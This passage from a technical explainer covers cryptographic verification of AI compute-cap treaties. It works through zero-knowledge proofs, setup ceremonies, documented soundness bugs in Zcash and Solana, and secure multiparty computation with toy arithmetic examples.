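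Sampling reduces the amount of computation that must be rerun. If a fraction p of the records is false, n random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. After 3,000 checks without a fault, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false, whether there are a million records or a trillion.

The drawback is that the verifier's own computer works on the declarer's model weights and customer data. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter there, and a malicious computer could send one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others. The parties would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate and guard every room very closely. With zero-knowledge proofs, the taps are the only verifier-owned devices that handle the readable data. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, which also relies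 on random challenges, leaves open whether the declarer reruns the work inside the verifier's enclosure, the verifier reruns it inside the declarer's, or the declarer supplies a zero-knowledge proof.

The preference for the room has since weakened. In a later note, Cankaya calls the draft outdated and admits underestimating how soon zero-knowledge proofs could be practical. The proofs are getting faster. The draft cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text). In August 2026 the start-up Attestable reported 53 tokens per second on a single H100 for a model with 31 billion weights. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Attestable has not named its proof system or published its proving time, and that outsiders cannot repeat the tests. The result is also for running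 a finished model, which is easier to prove than training one.

Cankaya doubts that a total of training FLOP reveals much about covert AI development, and wants evidence detailed enough to identify every piece of work. Peigné and colleagues, by contrast, treat a FLOP threshold as the most immediate use of their proofs. Checking that threshold is enough for a treaty that only caps compute.

Both approaches need reruns to match the original exactly, and a mismatch doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or a faulty chip. Treating every mismatch as a violation would produce false alarms that could undermine the agreement, while excusing them all would let a cheater blame the hardware. The parties would need an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches, such as referring them to a joint commission.

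A treaty could start with sealed rooms and switch to proofs later, since both would use the same taps and stored hashes. The choice of hash function would then matter again. In the scheme by Peigné and colleagues, checking one block of data with SHA-256 takes about 7,500 constraints, while following a 30-level path through a Merkle tree with Poseidon takes about 1,500. The scheme uses SHA-256 only for network traffic and Poseidon for everything the chips record. Negotiators who expected to switch would have to choose the hash functions before anyone installed the first tap, because nobody can convert an old hash into a new one without the original data.

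## Setup secrets, software faults and broken assumptions

Every proof described so far depends on soundness, which sometimes fails in practice. Two weeks after Google's researchers released the proof for their secret quantum circuit, the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof that seemed to show a circuit that beat Google's on every measure. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the firm had no such circuit, but had found mistakes in Google's proof software that let a false claim through. Google has corrected the software, and its scientific claims are unaffected.

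The firm announced what it had done, but a country that found such a mistake in a treaty's software would have good reason to keep quiet. Its false declarations would look just like honest ones, because both would consist of commitments that nobody can read and a proof that passes. When someone forges proofs to steal money, the victims eventually find that money is missing, but if a country were secretly 10,000 H100-equivalents over the cap, nobody would have a missing asset to notice.

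### The secrets behind a trusted setup

Groth16's trusted setup hides the position at which the verifier tests the polynomials, and whoever chose that position must then destroy it.

In the earlier example with two constraints, the position was t = 7. The prover has to supply a polynomial that gives the combined result when multiplied by (t − 1)(t − 2), and none exists for the false claim that 2 · 5 = 11. But a prover who knows that the verifier will test only t = 7 needs the two sides to agree only there. At t = 7, the false claim gives −36 and (t − 1)(t − 2) gives 30. Both are 8 on the 11-hour clock, so the prover can supply the number 1 and pass. In a real system, someone who knows the position can almost always find a number that fits.

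*The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, by the auditing firm zkSecurity, describes four more values that Groth16's setup derives from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept a copy of these secrets could forge proofs that nobody could tell from honest ones. The standard argument that Groth16 hides its witness is that someone with the setup secrets could produce identical-looking proofs without a witness. The secrets would not help anyone read Country A's figures, as long as the public parameters have the right form, which Country A can check.

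### How a ceremony works

Several parties can create the parameters together so that none of them ever holds the secrets. In the toy system, Country A picks the number 3 and publishes 2^3 = 8. Country B picks 6 and raises 8 to that power, which leaves 13. The position is now 3 · 6 = 18, which is 7 on the 11-hour clock, and 2^7 also leaves 13. With numbers of a realistic size, neither country could work out the position without the other's number. Each country then deletes its own number.

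One honest contributor is enough, because if Country B picks its number at random from 1 to 10 and deletes it, the position is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, no matter what number Country A picked or who it told.

In a real ceremony, each contributor applies its number to a long list of powers and proves that it treated the whole list consistently. *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau* (Baghery, 2025) cites the designers' estimate that checking one contribution could take 55 minutes for a program with about two million constraints. The warhead prototype has 11 times as many, so at the same rate each check would take about ten hours, which is no obstacle for a government.

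Groth16 needs two rounds of contributions. Any program up to a certain size can use the results of the first round, but the second must be run separately for each program. If the parties to a treaty changed a single rule that the program checks, such as the time allowed for a delivery, they would have to run the second round again.

This arrangement suits rival states because none of them has to trust another. Each can contribute from its own computer, running its own software, and check everyone else's contribution. A state that did its part honestly knows that the others can't forge proofs even if they all conspire. But if Country C didn't contribute, Countries A and B could pool their numbers and deceive it. A state that joined the treaty later would have to add its own number, and the others would have to switch to the new parameters.

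### Ceremonies that went wrong

Honest contributors can't make a setup ceremony secure if its recipe is wrong. Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide transaction amounts, launched in October 2016 with a recipe from an earlier research paper that contained an error. According to OSV's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019), the process produced extra values that let a cheat bypass one of the checks. The ceremony published these values, so deleting the contributors' secrets would not have prevented an attack. The Block's *Zcash Company discloses fixes to counterfeit vulnerability on the Zcash network* (2019) reports that anyone who had the transcript could have exploited the flaw.

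Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the company behind Zcash, noticed the error on March 1, 2018, while finishing a conference presentation, according to *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* (Hackett, 2019). An upgrade removed the flaw on October 28, 2018, two years after the launch. Until then, only four people knew about it, according to SiliconANGLE (2019), and an attacker could have made counterfeit coins without anyone detecting them.

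In early 2026 two smaller cryptocurrency projects, Veil and Foom, failed because their developers had skipped the second round of the setup. The software starts that round with the same placeholder in two parameters that must differ, and relies on the first contributor to change one of them. Since nobody contributed, the parameters stayed the same and anyone could forge a proof that passed. Both parameters are public, so anyone could have caught the mistake by comparing them. An attacker took everything in Veil's pool, about $5,000. Hackers acting to protect Foom's users emptied its contracts before a thief could. zkSecurity puts the amount at about $1.4 million and Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* (2026) at $2.26 million. zkSecurity calls these the first known exploits of live systems of this kind.

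### Proof systems without setup secrets

| Proof system | Setup secrets | If the treaty's rules change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Yes | Repeat the second round | Depends on the ceremony |
| PLONK with KZG commitments | Yes | Same parameters still work | Depends on the ceremony |
| Bulletproofs | None | Nothing to repeat | Checking time grows with the program |
| Hash-based proofs (STARKs) | None | Nothing to repeat | Proofs take tens or hundreds of kilobytes |

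Country A's sums and range proofs use Bulletproofs, which need no setup ceremony, so a compute cap needs one only if the treaty has rules that require a general-purpose proof. Even then, the parties can avoid a ceremony by using Bulletproofs or hash-based proofs. At the speed Bünz and colleagues measured, checking a Bulletproof for a program as large as the warhead prototype would take roughly nine minutes, compared with 23 milliseconds for Groth16, but one computer could still keep up with 89 updates a day. Hash-based proofs are faster to check than Bulletproofs and should also withstand quantum computers. The small size of Groth16 proofs matters most for blockchains, where thousands of computers check and store every proof.

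Pedersen commitments and Bulletproofs have one secret, the exponent that links g and h, which must stay unknown to everyone. If Country A chose h, it could pick the exponent first, such as 8 in the toy system, and publish h as 2^8, which equals 3 in that system. It could then open its commitments as any number.

The remedy is to compute h in a way that leaves nobody any choice. For its confidential transfers, the blockchain Solana takes a standard curve point as g and hashes it to get h, according to zkSecurity's audit report *Solana Confidential Transfers* (2025). Anyone can repeat the calculation, and the person who wrote the code knows no more about the exponent than anyone else. Bulletproofs need two more such numbers for every digit, or 512 for Country A's list of 256 digits, which the same method supplies. Rival states that distrust each other's hash functions could each compute a value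 for h with their own function and multiply the two. A cheat would then have to know the exponents behind both.

### Missing constraints

If a programmer forgets a check in a zk-SNARK program, the program accepts statements it should reject. Of the 35 constraints in the exemption rule for small sites, 32 ensure that d isn't negative. Without them, a site with 15,000 H100-equivalents could pass as exempt. Every honest declaration would still go through, so ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the mistake.

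*Understanding Security Vulnerabilities in SNARKs* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) covers 141 reported vulnerabilities, most of them in the programs that define what a proof has to show. Missing constraints caused more than 90% of the faults in those programs.

The most serious known case is again from Zcash. Its main private pool, Orchard, opened in May 2022 with a proof system that needs no trusted setup. The step that was supposed to check a multiplication on an elliptic curve lacked a constraint, so a cheat could feed in false inputs and still pass. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) report in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that Hornby found the flaw on May 29, 2026, using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, which had come out the day before. Shielded Labs, one of the groups that develop Zcash, had hired him to look for such problems. He wrote a complete exploit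 and ran it on a private test network, where it created unlimited counterfeit coins.

The developers fixed the flaw within days. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone had used it during the previous four years, since many of the world's best cryptographers had missed it, but they accept that cryptography alone can't settle the question. Schneier (2026), in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, sees this fragility as the fundamental problem with blockchains. The currency lost 31% of its value after the disclosure, according to The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%*. If a similar flaw were found in a treaty's proof system, countries would lose trust in each other's declarations, including the honest ones.

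### Values left out of the hash

The Fiat-Shamir method is safe only if the hash covers everything the verifier's equations use. If programmers leave one value out, the prover can compute the challenge first and then choose that value to make the equations balance. In April 2022 the security researcher Jim Miller reported this mistake in several open-source libraries, including some for Bulletproofs, and named it Frozen Heart.

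Solana made the same kind of mistake twice. Its confidential transfers use much the same ingredients as Country A's declaration, including hidden amounts that add up, short proofs like the either-or proof, and Bulletproofs. The first flaw, described in Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem*, could have let an attacker create unlimited tokens. Auditors found the second in June 2025, in an either-or proof about transaction fees, where the software mishandled the challenge that the prover picks for itself. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* says that the developers immediately paused confidential transfers. A four-week audit that September found no serious vulnerabilities but warned that the proof functions would be unsafe if reused outside Solana's own system.

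A treaty organization that borrowed code from a cryptocurrency might also inherit its faults. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) found the same omission in six general-purpose proof systems from six different teams. The firm invited readers to use two of them to prove a false claim, a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Each fix took a line or two of code. Four teams made theirs within a week of the report, and another took about four months.

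OtterSec gives several reasons why the mistake keeps coming back. Research papers usually describe the version with a live verifier and leave out what to hash. Proof systems have layers, and each layer's programmers may assume that another layer has done the hashing. Hashing also takes time, so developers want to do less of it. Tests run an honest prover, whose proofs pass with or without the mistake.

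### Assumptions that fail

Software can follow its specification exactly and still accept false proofs if the underlying mathematics is weaker than people thought. The security argument for Fiat-Shamir assumes the hash function outputs truly random numbers, but a real hash function is a short program that a prover can run inside the computation it is proving.

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) exploited this in *How to Prove False Statements* to attack GKR, a widely studied proof method that some real systems use. Whatever hash function the system used, they could build a program and prove a false output for it. They could also rewrite any existing program so that it gave the same result on every input, but a false result would have a passing proof. Testing the program's results would not reveal the change.

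The attack works only if the attacker writes the program. Under a treaty, Country A should therefore not supply the code that checks its own declarations. The parties should write it together and keep it short enough for people on each side to read every line.

Attacks can also come from a faster way to solve a problem that was believed to be hard. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. HAWK had been through two years of expert review. The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and it effectively halved the strength of the keys. Halving the strength of a 128-bit key reduces the number of steps needed to break it from 2^128 to 2^64. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

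The attack on HAWK is a warning to anyone planning to switch to newer cryptography to protect against quantum computers, although HAWK isn't a commitment scheme and relies on a different lattice problem from the commitments that would replace Pedersen's. A state could afford to run the same search against every scheme in a treaty, and it would have no reason to publish what it found. Using older hash functions with larger safety margins would reduce the risk but make the proofs bigger.

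### Separate programs and machine-checked code

Each state can write its own program for checking proofs, and the parties can investigate whenever two programs disagree. A fault in zcashd, the original program for the cryptocurrency Zcash, shows how this can help. From July 2020 to March 2026, zcashd failed to check the proofs in the currency's oldest pool when it added new blocks to the ledger. *Security Disclosure* (Wilcox, Hopwood and colleagues, 2026) traces this to an attempt to save time. The program looked at each block twice and left the proofs for the second pass, but the first pass could mark the whole block as checked, and the second pass then skipped it.

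A second program, Zebra, had gone live in 2023 and did check those proofs. If anyone had submitted a false proof after that, the two programs would have accepted different transactions, and the mismatch would have been public. The proofs were also still on the ledger, so the developers could recheck them all and establish that nobody had used the fault.

Zebra would not have exposed the flaw in Orchard, because separate programs that enforce the same incomplete constraints accept the same false proofs. Separate programs can also both have faults. *Several Zcash Vulnerabilities Successfully Remediated* (2026) reports that zcashd and Zebra both needed patches in April 2026.

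Guarding against a missing constraint takes a mathematical proof that the program enforces its rules, which a computer can check line by line. After the Orchard flaw, auditors wrote such a proof for the whole Orchard program in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They write in zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* that the proof gives them high confidence that the program matches Zcash's specification. They also warn that their review as a whole was not exhaustive, so areas where they found nothing could still contain faults.

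A machine-checked proof covers only the theorem it proves. *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)* (Singh, 2026) reports three bugs in the Fiat-Shamir code around a formally verified program. One let a prover reuse an old proof for a different public input. Under a compute cap, a prover might use such a bug to present last year's proof for this year's declaration.

Code also changes after it is audited. The company Axiom reports that its AI auditor found a serious fault in software from the firm StarkWare that human auditors had reviewed in July 2025. A programmer introduced the fault eleven months after that review while tidying the code. A treaty should therefore fix the exact version of the software and require a new review for every change.

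### Two proofs of the same statement

Country A could prove its total twice, once with Bulletproofs and once with a hash-based system that a different team wrote. It would then have to break both systems to cheat. The second proof adds little work, since a national declaration needs only a few hundred numbers.

Both proofs must refer to the same commitments, or Country A could use different figures in each. But if those are Pedersen commitments, a country that learned the exponent linking g and h could defeat both proofs at once. The second proof also adds a risk of leaks, because a fault that reveals secrets in either system would expose the figures. If the treaty states a rule badly, both proofs will check compliance with the rule as written.

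### Checks that do not use the proof

Zcash limits the damage from false proofs by keeping a public count of the coins entering and leaving each private pool and letting no more leave than went in, a rule its developers call the turnstile. In July 2026 they closed the Orchard pool to deposits and opened a new one, so that every coin leaving Orchard has to pass through the turnstile. Orchard held about 3.66 million coins, worth roughly $1.7 billion, and about 3.29 million were still there two days later. Galaxy Research, part of an investment firm, points out that if the pool holds fewer coins than its users are owed, the loss will fall on whoever leaves last. The turnstile can therefore limit the damage from a fraud long before it reveals the fraud. One of the flaws patched in April could have switched the turnstile off.

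Inspectors can catch some forged proofs by counting chips. Suppose Country A could forge range proofs and hid its excess by declaring an invented sixth facility with −50,000 H100-equivalents. If inspectors drew one of the six entries at random each month, they would have an 89% chance of reaching the invented one within a year. If Country A had padded its list to 64 entries with decoys, the chance would fall to 17%. Hiding the number of sites therefore makes the parties depend more on the proofs being sound.

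A treaty also has a way to recover that Zcash lacks. Zcash's old transactions belong to thousands of anonymous users, who would all have to come forward to prove them again. Country A holds every figure and random number behind its own declarations, so if someone found a flaw in the range proof software, it could use the corrected version to make new proofs for all its old commitments without revealing any figures. A country that had exploited the flaw could not do this, as long as the commitments were still binding.

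A country might claim to have lost its random numbers, so the treaty would have to require every country to keep its own and treat a loss as a violation. Each country would then have to guard years of old random numbers against spies.

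## Computing a joint total with secure multiparty computation

Firms X, Y and Z share a cap of 300,000 H100-equivalents, but none of them knows how much compute all three have. They need secure multiparty computation (MPC) to learn their total, or only whether it is under the cap.

### Splitting the figures into pieces

In additive secret sharing, the simplest kind of MPC, each firm splits its figure into random pieces. The firms work modulo 1,000,000, which means they keep only the last six digits of any sum. To split its figure of 90,000, Firm X picks 412,305 and 771,940 at random and then chooses 905,755 as the third piece, so that the three add up to 2,090,000, which counts as 90,000. It keeps the first piece and sends one of the remaining two to each of the other firms, which do the same with their own figures.

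| | Held by Firm X | Held by Firm Y | Held by Firm Z | Sum (last six digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm X's pieces | 412,305 | 771,940 | 905,755 | 90,000 |
| Firm Y's pieces | 250,118 | 333,007 | 526,875 | 110,000 |
| Firm Z's pieces | 698,450 | 120,600 | 240,950 | 60,000 |
| Subtotal | 360,873 | 225,547 | 673,580 | 260,000 |

Each firm adds up the three pieces it holds and publishes the subtotal. The three subtotals add up to 1,260,000, which counts as 260,000. In this example, the firms are also the computing parties, which hold the pieces and do the arithmetic. They could instead send the pieces to outside servers.

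The wrap-around keeps a single piece from revealing anything about a firm's count, because each piece on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999,999. If Firm X instead split 90,000 into ordinary positive numbers, a firm that received 70,000 would know that X had at least 70,000 chips. The modulus has to be larger than any total the firms could plausibly reach, because a true total of 1,260,000 would also come out as 260,000.

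Each party can add the pieces it holds without contacting the others, as De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK: Demystifying the multiverse of MPC protocols*, a survey of MPC methods. The firms send six messages to hand out the pieces and six to share the subtotals, which is only 96 bytes at eight bytes per number. If a message takes a tenth of a second to arrive, the whole computation takes about a fifth of a second.

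### What Firm X can work out

Firm X sees 250,118 from Firm Y, 698,450 from Firm Z and the other two subtotals. It can also subtract the pieces of its own figure from those subtotals to learn, for example, that the pieces of Y's and Z's figures that Firm Y holds add up to 453,607.

None of this helps Firm X find Firm Y's figure. Suppose X guesses that Y has 50,000 and Z has 120,000. Y's two remaining pieces would then have to add up to 799,882. A million pairs do, and for each pair, some set of pieces of Z's figure matches everything X has seen. The same is true of every other way to divide 170,000 between Y and Z, so X has no reason to prefer one to another.

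X does learn that the other two firms hold 170,000 between them, because it can subtract its own 90,000 from the total. Announcing the total would reveal this whatever the method. If satellite images suggest that Firm Y has about 110,000, X can also estimate Firm Z's figure. The firms may therefore want to announce only that they are under the cap.

### Multiplying hidden numbers

Announcing only whether the total is within the cap takes more work than announcing the total. Additions are enough to produce the total, but a comparison also requires multiplying hidden numbers. No party can do that with its own pieces alone, because each number is a sum of pieces and the product of two sums includes cross products, such as X's piece of one number times Y's piece of the other.

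The usual solution is a multiplication triple, a set of three hidden numbers a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = a · b. The parties prepare triples in advance and hold them in pieces. To multiply x by y, they publish d = x − a and e = y − b. These reveal nothing about x and y, because a and b are random. Each party can then compute its piece of the product, because

x · y = c + d · b + e · a + d · e

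and d and e are now public.

For example, take x = 7 and y = 5 on the 11-hour clock, where the product 35 counts as 2. With a = 4 and b = 9, c is 36, which counts as 3. The parties publish d = 7 − 4 = 3 and e = 5 − 9 = −4, which counts as 7. Each party multiplies its piece of b by 3 and its piece of a by 7, and adds both to its piece of c. The first party also adds d · e = 21.

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Hidden number |
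|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of a | 6 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Pieces of b | 2 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Pieces of c | 5 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Pieces of the product | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The parties must use each triple only once. If they used the same a for two different values of x, the published numbers would reveal the difference between those values.

### Comparing the total with the cap

The firms keep their subtotals secret and turn them into pieces of the headroom, which is the cap minus the joint total. One firm subtracts its subtotal from 300,000, and the other two subtract theirs from zero. The pieces add up to a headroom of 40,000, which stays hidden. If the group were 10,000 over the cap, the headroom would be −10,000, which wraps around to 990,000. The firms therefore need to know whether the headroom is in the lower half of the range from 0 to 999,999, which means they are within the cap, or in the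 upper half, which means they are over it.

They start with a prepared random number that nobody knows, say 725,310, which they hold in pieces both as a whole number and as separate binary digits. They add it to the headroom and publish the result, 765,310. Since the random number could have been anything, the result reveals nothing about the headroom.

If the headroom is between 0 and 499,999, the random number must be between 265,311 and 765,310. The firms therefore compare the hidden random number with two public numbers, 765,310 and 265,310. It is at most the first and more than the second, so the group is under the cap. If the group were 10,000 over, the published number would be 715,310, and 725,310 would lie outside the range from 215,311 to 715,310. (When the range runs past zero, the firms correct the answer using the published number.)

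Each comparison finds the highest binary digit where the two numbers differ. Suppose the hidden number is 5 (101 in binary) and the public number is 6 (110). The parties record a hidden 1 for the top digits, which agree, and a hidden 0 for each of the other two pairs, which differ. Multiplying from the top gives the running products 1, 0 and 0. The drop from 1 to 0 marks the first difference, and the public number has a 1 there, so it is larger. The parties must also hide the position of the drop, since revealing it would narrow down the random number and therefore the headroom.

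Numbers up to a million have 20 binary digits. If the parties multiply these digits in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, they need about five rounds. A round is one exchange of messages that every party has to wait for. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) found that the number of rounds limits this kind of MPC more than the amount of data does.

### What a comparison costs

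*Efficient Multi-Party Secure Comparison over Different Domains with Preprocessing Assistance* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cuts the number of rounds by multiplying up to ten digits at once. This requires more preparation, since multiplying eight digits at once uses 255 prepared products. The paper times its method against Rabbit, a leading protocol from 2021, on 10,000 comparisons of 32-digit numbers. The tests ran on one computer, which simulated both a local network and a long-distance one with a delay of 100 milliseconds.

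| Protocol | Protects against | Local network | Long distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | Curious parties | 0.75 s | 13.3 s |
| Wang and colleagues | Curious parties | 0.27 s | 6.1 s |
| Rabbit | Cheating parties | 2.3 s | 27.3 s |
| Wang and colleagues | Cheating parties | 1.1 s | 11.4 s |

A joint cap needs only one such check per declaration round. Even a single check requires every round of messages, so over a long distance it would take roughly a second, compared with a fifth of a second for the plain sum.

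These times may not include preparing the random numbers, which Wang and colleagues note can take dozens of times as much work as the live computation. According to Blanton and Kamm's report on a 2025 seminar, *Building Privacy-Preserving Technologies of Societal Impact*, it is often unclear whether published timings include this preparation. But even at 50 times the slowest figure in the table, 10,000 comparisons would take only about 23 minutes.

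The new protocol also relies on a dealer, an outsider that prepares the random numbers and then leaves. The dealer never handles the firms' figures, but it knows the random number 725,310. If one of the firms told it the published number, 765,310, it could subtract 725,310 to find the headroom of 40,000. Firms that can't agree on a dealer have to prepare the random numbers together, which takes longer but is practical for one comparison.

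Two computing parties can avoid most of the rounds with garbled circuits. One party writes the comparison as a network of simple logical steps and encrypts the table of possible results for each step. The other party receives keys that unlock one entry per table, so it can follow the computation to the end without learning what the entries mean. In tests by De Viti and colleagues, garbled circuits compared numbers faster than the other protocols for honest-but-curious parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from what they see. Garbled circuits also sent by far the most data, and on a slow connection a protocol that also protects against cheating was faster.

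A secure enclave, a sealed area inside a processor, could do the comparison even faster. But the firms would have to trust the manufacturer, and *Secure Computation for Business Data* (2020), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, found that Intel's version had repeated security failures. Participants in the seminar that Blanton and Kamm describe saw this as a reason for rival countries to prefer MPC. Anyone can inspect MPC software or write their own version, but only some countries can make or examine such chips.

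### Catching a cheat during the computation

The simple sum gives the right answer only if every firm follows the protocol. If Firm Z published 613,580 as its subtotal instead of 673,580, the total would be 200,000. The other firms wouldn't notice, because an honest subtotal looks just as random. JASON points out the same weakness in a system that researchers used for a real survey, where the server adding up the masked figures could have changed the total by any amount.

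The usual defense is an authentication code for each hidden number. The parties create a secret key that none of them knows and hold it in pieces. The code for a number is the number times the key, and they hold that in pieces too. (They prepare codes for random numbers in advance and use those numbers to mask the real ones.)

If the number is 7 and the key is 4, the code is 4 · 7 = 28, which is 6 on the 11-hour clock. A firm that adds 2 to its piece changes the number to 9, whose code is 36, or 3 on the clock. To avoid detection, the firm would have to add 4 · 2 = 8 to its piece of the code, but it doesn't know that the key is 4.

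The parties can check the code without revealing the key. After publishing a number, each party multiplies it by its piece of the key and subtracts the result from its piece of the code. The parties commit to their results before revealing them, so nobody can change theirs after seeing the others'. For the correct number, 7, the results add up to 6 − 7 · 4 = −22, which is 0 on the clock. For the false 9, they add up to 6 − 9 · 4 = −30, which is 3 on the clock, and the parties stop.

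A cheat could still guess the right change to the code, which works one time in 11 here but only about once in 10^19 attempts with a 64-bit prime as the modulus. The modulus of 1,000,000 would be a bad choice because it isn't prime. If the key is even, as half of all keys are, adding 500,000 to a number leaves its code unchanged, since 500,000 times any even number is a multiple of 1,000,000. A cheat could then turn a headroom of −10,000, which counts as 990,000, into 490,000, and the group would appear to be under the cap. De Viti and colleagues explain that systems with moduli like this one add extra digits to the numbers and the key, which makes this kind of cheating very unlikely to succeed.

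False triples would also produce wrong answers, so the parties open a random sample of the triples, check that c = a · b, and discard the ones they opened. Protection of this kind made the comparisons in the table take two to four times as long. JASON describes a less demanding option that catches cheating only some of the time, perhaps half, but when it does, it produces proof that anyone can check. This option suits parties that would face severe penalties for cheating, as firms under a legally binding cap might.

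An authentication code reveals that someone cheated, but usually not who. A firm that expects the group to be over the cap could therefore spoil the computation every time and blame the others. Some protocols identify at least one cheater, and others guarantee a result only if most of the computing parties are honest. Without such a protocol, the firms would need a rule for rounds that end with no answer, such as counting the whole group as over the cap until a round succeeds.

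### Tying a firm's pieces to its commitment

The codes protect an honest firm from a dishonest one, but they don't protect the verifier, who is outside the group. All three firms benefit from a total under the cap, and if they conspired, they could invent the key, the codes and the total. Firm X could also enter 60,000 instead of 90,000 without breaking the protocol, since MPC accepts whatever number a party enters.

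Pedersen commitments solve both problems for a sum. Each firm first publishes a commitment to its figure, and then splits both the figure and the randomness into pieces. It also publishes a commitment to each piece. In the toy system modulo 23, suppose Firm X's figure is 4 and its randomness is 3, which gives the commitment 18:

| Held by | Piece of the figure | Piece of the randomness | Commitment |
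|---|---|---|---|
| Firm X | 7 | 2 | 2^7 · 3^2 leaves 2 |
| Firm Y | 9 | 5 | 2^9 · 3^5 leaves 9 |
| Firm Z | 10 | 7 | 2^10 · 3^7 leaves 1 |
| All three | 4 | 3 | 2 · 9 · 1 = 18 |

Firms Y and Z each check that the piece they received matches its commitment. Anyone can check that the three commitments multiply to 18. If X tried to enter 2 by changing its first piece to 5, the first commitment would be 12 and the product would be 16.

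Instead of wrapping around at 1,000,000, the pieces now have to wrap around at the same number as the exponents. That number is 11 in the toy system and about 10^77 in a real one, where each piece takes 32 bytes, which is still very little data.

The same commitments also reveal a false subtotal. Firm Z publishes the sum of the pieces it holds and the sum of their randomness, and anyone can check these against the product of the three commitments to those pieces. If they don't match, Firm Z has cheated. *Committed MPC* (Frederiksen, Pinkas and Yanai) uses commitments to the pieces in place of authentication codes for computations of any kind.

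*Audit-or-Cast* (Rojjha, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same way of committing to pieces in elections, where each voter splits a vote among several vote counters. Voters sign the commitment to each piece. To assign blame when the commitments don't fit a voter's proof, the counters publish the signed versions. A counter that can't produce the voter's signature is at fault, and if all of them can, the voter is. The three firms could settle disputes the same way.

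Firm X can build its commitment from its data centers' commitments, just as Country A did. Inspectors who count the chips at one site can then check a number that feeds directly into the joint total. Each firm should also attach a range proof to its commitment, to rule out negative figures.

### Proving the answer to outsiders

*Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Baum, Damgård and Orlandi, 2014) extended the idea to any computation. It added commitments to SPDZ, a protocol that uses authentication codes, so that anyone with the record of the messages can check the result, even if every computing party cheated. The live part of the computation takes about twice as much work as in ordinary SPDZ.

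To check only whether the three firms' total is within the cap, the verifier can derive a commitment to the joint headroom from their commitments, as it did for Country A. Each firm holds only a piece of the headroom and its randomness, so no single firm can make the range proof, but the firms can compute it together with MPC.

*Publicly Auditable MPC-as-a-Service with succinct verification and universal setup* (Kanjalkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that makes zk-SNARKs this way. In a test auction, 32 servers found the highest of 125 secret bids and proved that the result was correct. This took about four minutes, including 20 seconds for the proof, and anyone could check the result in about 50 milliseconds. Checking a joint cap takes one comparison instead of 125 and would probably need far fewer servers. The system needs a trusted setup, but the parties can reuse it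 when the rules change.

Even if all the servers collude, they can't prove a false answer, but they could combine their shares to read every bid.

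## Who runs the computation and how many of them would have to collude

With additive sharing, Firm X keeps one piece of its figure to itself, so Firms Y and Z could pool everything they hold and still learn only what the joint total tells them. But the computation needs all three firms' subtotals, so any one firm can stop it by withholding its own. Other ways of splitting a number let a group choose how many computing parties would have to collude to read the figures, and how many would have to withdraw to block the result.

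### Curious parties and cheating parties

An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. A malicious party may do anything, such as send false numbers, tell different parties different things, or stop halfway. The collusion threshold, t, is the largest number of the n computing parties that can pool what they hold and still learn nothing.

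Keeping the figures secret and getting the right answer can require different numbers of honest parties. DAP, a draft internet standard for collecting usage statistics from software, splits each measurement between two servers. Geoghegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *DAP* that the measurements stay secret if either server is honest, but the total is reliable only if both are. Either server could change the total by any amount, or refuse to answer. That may be tolerable for counting browser errors, but a rival state running one of the servers could make a group of countries appear to exceed its cap.

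### Splitting a number with a curve

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir found a way to split a number into five pieces so that any three reveal it and any two reveal nothing. The method works because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

Suppose several countries share a cap, and five computing parties check it: the United States, China, one ally of each, and a neutral country. To share the number 4, a declarer picks a random parabola that equals 4 at position 0, such as 4 + 3x + 2x², and sends each party the curve's value at that party's position. Another declarer shares the number 5 with the curve 5 + x + 4x². On the 11-hour clock, the parties hold:

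| Position | Computing party | Share of 4 | Share of 5 | Sum of its shares | Product of its shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 9 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | China | 7 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | US ally | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | Chinese ally | 4 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | Neutral | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The parties at positions 1, 2 and 3 can find the value at position 0 by taking three times the first share, subtracting three times the second and adding the third. For the number 4, this gives 27 − 21 + 9 = 15, which is 4 on the clock. Any other three parties can do the same with different multipliers.

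The United States and its ally hold only two points. For every number from 0 to 10, exactly one parabola passes through their two points and equals that number at position 0. The declarer picked the curve at random, so all 11 numbers are equally likely. In general, t + 1 shares reveal the number, where t is the threshold. Here t = 2, so it takes three shares.

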